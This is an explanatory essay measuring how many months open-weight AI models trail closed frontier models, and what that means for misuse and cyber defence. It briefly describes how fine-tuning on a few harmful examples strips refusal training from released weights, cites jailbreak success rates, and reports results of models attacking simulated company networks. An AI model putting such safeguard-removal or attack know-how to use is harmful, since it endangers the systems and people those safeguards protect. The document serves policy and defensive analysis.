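# How far open-weight AI models lag the closed frontier, and what the lag means for misuse

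## Open weights, closed models and what a lag means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The frontier consists of the most capable models known at a given date, which in recent years have been closed. The lag is the time open-weight models take to reach the same level, and estimates of it run from a few months to about a year.

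The lag matters for misuse because the developer of a closed model can refuse users, monitor them and cut them off, but can do none of this once the parameters are public. Suppose a new closed model is very good at breaking into computers. Its developer can let a few security teams use it first, and those teams have until the first comparable open-weight release to fix the vulnerabilities they find with it. Whether that is long enough depends partly on the lag and partly on how fast people can fix them.

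### What a download hands over

A language model produces its answers by running a prompt through a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

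People often call open-weight models open source, but developers usually publish the weights without the training data or training code. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since nobody needs the training data to run or alter a model.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out the practical consequences of releasing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, with far less money and skill than training from scratch takes. They can also shrink it, merge it with another model, pass it on to others, and run it on their own machine or a rented one, where the developer can't see what they do with it.

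Closed developers use several safeguards, but only refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, would be included in downloaded weights. The rest depend on control of the interface: customer identity checks, filters on prompts and responses, monitoring for patterns of abuse, account bans, fixes that reach every user at once and, as a last resort, withdrawal of the model.

Attackers can quickly undo an open-weight model's refusal training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and others in which the attacker prompted the model to write those examples. Once one competent team has removed a model's safety training and reposted it, people with no particular skill can download that version. These points come from Concordia AI,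 a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM series of open-weight models, so an open-weight developer is itself describing what it gives up by releasing weights.

Release is also permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but copies on private disks remain. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party can shut down. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights can do little more than warn people.

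The difference between open-weight and closed models is still one of degree. Users can jailbreak a closed model by wording requests to get around its safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, although the report's 2026 edition reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so fewer people can use them than can download them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the risk from those models lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

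### What open weights are good for

The same properties that worry security people make open weights useful. A hospital or a bank can run a model without sending its records to another company. Users pay only for the computing power. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also cites independence from the provider as a benefit, because nobody can alter or retire a model that a business has already built on. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, which a large company might never do.

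Some studies of how models work internally also depend on open weights, because an API does not supply the parameters. AISI relies on open weights for part of its safety research. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own systems during an incident without asking a provider for permission. Open release therefore helps some defenders as well as some attackers, and an account of misuse needs to include both.

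In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government not restrict open weights at the time, but keep measuring the lag between leading closed models and open ones. The agency's test was marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what closed models, other technologies and already-public weights make possible. By that test, a model no better than the open models released last year adds very little risk. The hard cases are the releases that first make a dangerous ability available in weights anyone can copy, and the lag indicates how long after the closed frontier those releases are likely to come. One weakness of the test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, is that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

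### Lag, score gap and the direction of looking

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same test on the same day.

Converting between a score gap and a time lag requires knowing how fast the frontier moves. Open-weight models that trail by four months will be about four points behind if the best closed score rises by one point a month, and about twelve points behind if it rises by three. The score gap can therefore grow while the lag stays constant, and people who quote the two interchangeably will disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. For misuse, the lag is more useful because defenders need to know how many months they have to prepare.

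An example shows how the lag is measured. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. R1 passed several of the same score levels on standard tests.

The 4.3-month lag can be dated to January 2025 or September 2024, depending on whether it is measured backward or forward. In January 2025, it was how far back one had to go to find a closed frontier equal to the best open-weight model at the time. Measured from September 2024, it would have been the time open-weight models needed to reach that month's closed frontier.

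A little notation makes the difference plain. For a score level *x*, let *c(x)* be the date a closed model first reached it and *o(x)* the date an open-weight model first did. The lag at that level is

*L(x) = o(x) − c(x)*.

The backward-looking lag records this interval at *o(x)*, when both dates are known, while the forward-looking lag records it at *c(x)*, when *o(x)* is still in the future. In mid-October 2024, an observer could say only that the forward-looking lag for o1-preview was at least one month. Likewise, for every closed model that no open-weight model has matched today, we know only a minimum lag, which grows until a match appears.

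Averaging the lags of recent closed models that open-weight models have already matched gives too low a figure, because the models with long lags have not yet been matched and are left out. Grouping the intervals by the open-weight model's release date avoids that bias but measures only past lags. Defenders care about the forward-looking lag, and to estimate it they have to assume that the next interval will resemble the last few.

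Even in this simple case, the measured lag depends on which models and dates are compared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes R1 as comparable on a number of tests to the full o1, which OpenAI released only in December 2024, and measuring from that release would give a much shorter lag. However, a closed model's public release date understates how far ahead its developer is. A commenter in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) noted that o1-preview was much weaker than the o1 that OpenAI was still training when it made the announcement. As the thread's title shows, DeepSeek was claiming rough parity in November 2024, two months before R1's weights came out, but for misuse the lag ends when people can download the weights.

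Anyone estimating the lag also has to state whether the frontier includes models that the public cannot use. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Leaving it out makes the lag look shorter. An estimate meant to inform defence should include restricted models, because defenders may get early access to them.

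### The case for a head start

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly, often to that of a gaming computer within a couple of years. She argues that keeping it from bad actors permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, which would work less and less well. Delay is more realistic, provided that people use the time. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders.

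Put in full, the argument has three steps:

1. Closed developers reach a dangerous capability first.
2. Gated access gives that capability to defenders.
3. Defenders finish their protections before an open-weight model arrives.

It fails if any one of them fails, and they can fail for quite different reasons.

**Closed developers reach new capabilities first.** *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the biggest spenders should lead. Training keeps getting cheaper. An image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let small developers match earlier capabilities, but they also let the largest developers reach new ones with the same budget. The leaders therefore tend to encounter new dangers before everyone else.

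The lag gives time to prepare only if four conditions hold. First, the leading developers must keep their weights private, and nothing in the economics makes them do so. If the largest spender publishes its weights, the lag is zero. Second, the weights must be safe from theft. Third, somebody must test for the dangerous ability, because a capability that nobody has noticed gives no warning. Fourth, the ability must come from expensive training. Toner worries that a new technique could instead suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

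**Gated access gives the capability to defenders.** Gated access means offering a capable model, or its riskier functions, only to approved users, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) describes policies ranging from promoting low-risk tools widely to denying high-risk ones by default, with defenders getting priority throughout.

The head start is the period in which approved defenders have a capability that no open-weight model yet offers. It can be shorter or longer than the lag. If the forward-looking lag is four months and approval takes six weeks, the head start is about two and a half months. If defenders get the model before its public announcement, the head start is longer than the lag. Defenders got no special advantage from o1-preview, because OpenAI sold it to ordinary subscribers from the first day.

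Gating works only if approved users don't leak their access and outsiders can't get the same ability by jailbreaking a rival's closed model. The developers' access programmes must also include the right defenders. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, observes that large technology firms are well represented in these programmes, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved.

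**Defenders finish in time.** After a model finds flaws in a program, somebody still has to decide which are urgent, write the fixes and get users to install them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that defenders who keep working at human speed will lose this race even with good tools. Much of the necessary work does not involve AI. Toner's examples include training the staff of infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, and some of that takes years.

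One reply is that the deadline does not matter much, because defenders will always have a newer model than attackers who rely on downloads. Toner partly accepts this, as one part of a wider effort. The argument seems most plausible for software, where a better model may find a weakness before a weaker one can exploit it. Pilz and colleagues suspect that in biotechnology attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

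The argument also oversimplifies the deadline. When an open-weight model is released, defenders who were never on an approved list get it too, and Tse and colleagues argue that this can make a society more resilient if defences improve faster than attackers gain ground. An open-weight developer can also move the deadline. Z.AI planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 but first gave vetted security partners gated access to test the model in controlled settings.

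## The lag on general benchmarks

Most measurements of the lag come from general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but researchers have run these tests on far more models than they have tested for hacking or biology. The estimates published in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from differences in the tests used and in the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

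### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fitted from its results on many benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and searched backwards for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, and four months is the average of the daily lags.

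An ECI score is an estimate, so the researchers needed a rule for "significantly better". They used bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, with some results repeated and others left out, and refitting the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

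That rule is generous because a model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the two rules differ. Its ECI is 151.6. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 150.0 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level that day, so the model was five months behind at its release. The lag then grew daily and would have passed six months by the end of Epoch's period if no better open-weight model had been released.

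The 5% rule can shorten this lag. Kimi K2.6 is 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini). If Kimi scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, it counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag is measured from the release of the next model that is clearly better. That might be GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, released on 11 December), for a lag of 4.3 months, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, released on 5 February), for a lag of 2.4 months. The overlap alone doesn't show which lag applies, because Epoch compares two models' scores within each refit, and some of the uncertainty may move both scores together.

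Epoch also found that the best open-weight model scored, on average over time, 8 ECI points below the frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the confidence interval is equivalent to six months to a little over nine.

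So the same index gives a lag of four, six or seven months. Four months is close to the shortest lag that is plausible given the data, so a cautious defender could sensibly plan around it. Six months seems better as a best guess. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

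### Public tests and private ones

A private benchmark is a test whose questions are not published, so developers cannot easily train on them. In May 2026 the WeirdML team, which built a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, measured the lag on 17 benchmarks. It found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

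The method works like the earlier o1-preview example. The team set marks on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each mark to when an open-weight model first did. The team dated each of the resulting intervals, about 110 in total, to the open-weight model's release and smoothed them into one curve for public tests and another for private tests.

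These intervals tend to be longer than the lag of the newest open-weight model on its release day. Suppose the best open-weight score jumps from 20% to 35%. The new model ends the intervals for 25%, 30% and 35% on the same day, but closed models may have passed 25% many months before they passed 35%. If so, the average interval is longer than the time since a closed model first scored 35%. One of the intervals that Kimi K2.5 ended on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was about ten months, although the team accepted that the model itself was less far behind. The figure of eight to ten months therefore probably overstates how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open-weight model. The same effect applies to the public tests, so it doesn't readily explain why the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long.

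**Training towards public tests.** Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test improves. Both can happen with closed models too, so they would explain the difference only if they happened more with open-weight models, which Epoch and the WeirdML team both think is plausible.

The comparison can't prove that open-weight models do worse on the private tests because the questions are unpublished, since those tests also cover different subjects. Open-weight models trailed furthest in the category the team called reasoning, where all three benchmarks are private. They may be weaker at reasoning problems even when the questions are public.

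**Faulty hosting.** People who run a private test don't want to send its questions to the model's developer. For Chinese open-weight models, they often use another company's servers, and the company agrees to keep no data. WeirdML, Epoch and METR (a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete) all do this. Some hosts run the models with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower the scores, which would lengthen the measured lag on private tests in particular.

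Few benchmarks cover every important model. If nobody tested the first open-weight model good enough to reach a given score, the measured interval runs until a later one reaches it, which overstates the lag. A missing closed model can make the lag look too short. The researchers rejected intervals where a missing model would probably have made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers reversed some of its rejections but none of its acceptances. They published the reasons for each decision so others can check them, but the result still depends a good deal on judgement.

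Scores vary a little from run to run, so the first model to pass a threshold often does so by chance. If a benchmark tests ten closed models and three open-weight ones, all with a true score just below 50%, a closed model is more likely to pass 50% first. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones. The team acknowledged this bias but did not correct for it.

Some of the private tests have been exposed to closed developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests pass through a closed developer's servers whenever someone tests its model. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, it made the lag on private tests look longer than it was. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests are better evidence, because each has a single organisation running every model.

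Hosting faults, luck and leaks all inflate the private lag, as would thin testing of open-weight models, so the true figure could well be below eight months. A separate US government evaluation avoided some of these problems and still found a long lag, which suggests that they don't account for the whole difference.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months.

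CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This match makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, though a question-and-answer test might miss a fault that appears only during long tasks.

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model succeeds is

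*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*.

The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

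CAISI fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and the Chinese line was about eight months behind. Overall, V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but the individual results were much less even.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
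| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The two software tests are the most useful for separating the effect of a test being private from the effect of its subject. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. This fits the idea that open-weight developers train towards public tests, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and PortBench seems to be harder. Secrecy can't explain the whole lag, since V4 Pro also did badly on the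 hacking challenges, which CAISI doesn't count among its held-out tests. Some of the lag probably comes from difficult tasks that take many steps.

The eight-month figure also depends on weighting. CAISI gave equal weight to mathematics, natural sciences, software engineering, hacking and abstract reasoning. A suite with more mathematics would have put V4 Pro closer to the frontier. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in how Chinese models compare, so it helps that CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

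Other people placed the same model much nearer the frontier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published benchmark results as putting V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. DeepSeek's technical paper was more modest than its scores, saying that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

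All four estimates are for the same model, so the range from two to eight months comes entirely from differences in measurement. I would not average them. The two-month figures come from developer-selected tests or a single index, while CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not easily have prepared for.

CAISI's lag also compares American with Chinese models, which is slightly different from comparing closed with open-weight models. The two lags were close in 2026 because most of the best open-weight models were Chinese. They differ more over a longer period, partly because the leading open-weight models of the early years included American ones from Meta. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. When the WeirdML team reran its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the lag was notably longer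 before July 2024 and almost unchanged afterwards.

### How the lag has changed

In 2024 Epoch estimated the lag at about a year. Its main example, TIME reported, was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 but came out about 16 months later, in July 2024. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the same model was only 71 days behind when it was released.

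Both figures can be right because they are *L(x)* at two different score levels. Llama 3.1 405B surpassed the original GPT-4, and it came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The closed frontier had moved slowly in the intervening year, so an open-weight model could take 16 months to reach GPT-4's level and, in the same release, get within about two months of the newest closed model.

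In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, but this figure is hard to compare with its 2024 estimate. The average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the months when the 2024 report had put open models about a year behind. Much of the apparent fall from twelve months to three must therefore come from the change of method.

Comparing the three months in that estimate with the four in May 2026 is better, but the increase is small and the later average covers only five months. The score gaps of 7 and 8 points are less comparable than they look, because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October edition and 147 in the May edition, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both.

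The lag changed fastest around the release of DeepSeek's R1. Shortly before that release, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard math problems. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, trailed by 9.8 months on yaroslavvb's measure, the longest lag in that series. R1 came out less than four weeks later and was 4.3 months behind o1-preview. The WeirdML team found that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

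Score gaps followed a similar path. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Closed models' average lead fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August and close to zero in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 by mid-2026.

R1 may not have been so close to the frontier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post by the WeirdML team, reported in 2025 that eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model, including R1 and its May update, had matched the o1 models on WeirdML. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay closed developers for. The claim about R1 is too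 sweeping to take literally, but it is a reason to doubt that parity on the tests of early 2025 meant parity in use.

Since May 2026, estimates of the lag have depended heavily on which index is used. In June, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the lag had shrunk from a peak of nearly 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through a similar chart, and the line reaches zero lag on 3 December 2026.

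Dborin did not believe the forecast. He repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, and the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. He also noted that much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding. An index that weights coding heavily could show open-weight models catching up even if they weren't catching up in other areas. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from the same month, redrew the chart with ECI scores and did not show the same collapse in the lag at the end.

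On 3 December, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and counted only closed models that the public could use.

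Other recent estimates are longer. In September, Mozilla used METR's measurements of task length to put the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch's. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag, six to seven months, on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability.

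These series don't clearly show whether the lag is shrinking or growing. One index shows it shrinking, the WeirdML team's 17 benchmarks show it growing since R1's release, and Dborin's average is flat. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed within a band of a few months since early 2025, dropping suddenly when a strong open-weight model comes out and growing steadily in between.

### Why the true lag is probably longer

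All these estimates date a capability from the first closed model that outsiders could test, so they understate how far ahead the developer is, as they did with o1.

The difference is large for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch's table lists as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Counting from the earlier date would add almost four months to the lag at o3's level, although the model OpenAI first described may have differed somewhat from the one it released.

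The estimates can also miss restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results to receive an ECI, and Raschka leaves out closed models the public can't use.

Overall, unreleased closed models make every lag figure here more likely to be too short than too long. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, but these don't cancel the effect, since the lag ends only when the weights are public. Missing test results for open models can make the lag look too long. Epoch's May table, for example, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro without an ECI score, so that release could not shorten Epoch's estimate. Any extra lag from unreleased closed models adds to defenders' head start only if defenders get access to those models.

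Hardware makes the lag longer for some attackers. Mozilla's four-month figure is for models running on commercial servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Criminals can get around much of this limit by renting computing power. Those who want to keep everything on a home computer have to wait longer, although Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched earlier frontier performance within a year or less.

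### What a four-month lag means for task length

METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. If that length doubles about every four months, an open-weight model four months behind the closed frontier can handle tasks half as long as frontier models can, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long.

In general, if *T* is the closed frontier's task length, *L* the lag and *D* the doubling time, the best open-weight model's task length is

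*T × 2^(−L/D)*.

Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. It also calculated a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. The table is based on a closed frontier of 10 hours and both doubling times.

| Lag | Open-weight task length if the frontier doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.1 hours | 7.8 hours |
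| 4 months | 5.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 6 months | 3.5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 8 months | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 10 months | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

The disagreement over the lag therefore matters. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight model can handle tasks that would take a person most of a working day by the shortest estimates of the lag, and about two hours by the longest.

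Like the score gap, the difference in hours can grow while the lag stays constant. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, open-weight models are at 5 hours when closed models reach 10, and four months later the figures are 10 and 20. A defender worried about what a model can do with 10 hours of work still has four months between closed models reaching that level and open-weight models matching it.

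Some misuse could begin before the deadline the table suggests, while open-weight models are still short of the task length at which a closed model first caused concern. A 5-hour task length means the model has a 50% success rate on tasks of that length, and it will still complete some longer ones. An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked, and who loses little when it fails, can run the model repeatedly until it succeeds.

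## The lag in tests of hacking ability

Several groups have tested hacking ability directly, and their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about four to seven months. Only one set of tests included both short, single-skill problems and a long attack, and open-weight models came closer to the frontier on the short problems.

### Short tasks and a long attack

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. Each may have been the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

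One part of the comparison consisted of 70 tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. AISI sorted them by the human experience they call for. Someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 suit a person with one to three years in security, 19 suit a person with three to ten years, and 8 need a decade or more. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.)

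At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

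For the other part, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. The range it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

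On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier on the range by more than seven months.

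AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to sustain such a long plan. If planning was the problem, ordinary progress on long office or programming jobs could fix it, even if no developer tried to improve hacking ability.

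Open-weight models took four months to reach the closed frontier of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. As of July, defenders knew only the minimum time open-weight models would take to match the April models.

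### Building exploits

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, which puts the lag at about four months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is useful mainly for its detail on how models build exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws.

ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The test's 16 milestones range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of all milestones a model reached, so a model can get a respectable score without taking over the browser.

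CAISI's other main test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, comes from a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles from a training site at Arizona State University. The score is the percentage solved.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (milestones reached) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (puzzles solved) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

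GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a very large gap for a lag of four months, because the closed frontier had moved so far since Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on the puzzles, so which model is at the frontier depends on the kind of hacking.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on a combined score, which CAISI calculated with the exam-marking method it had used for V4 Pro. On the puzzles alone, GLM-5.2 did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, which had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier evaluation.

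CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is a six-month lag, compared with four months for hacking. Hacking was therefore one of GLM-5.2's stronger areas by CAISI's measure, though V4 Pro had done badly on the same puzzles two months earlier.

### Kimi K3 completes the range once

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together and found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

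On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four publicly available closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the two most reliable of them in six and seven runs out of ten.

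Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But that one success shows that a model about to be released openly could carry out the attack from start to finish. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and it already has access to the network.

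On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this test don't mean much. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of the target, the top of the scale, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

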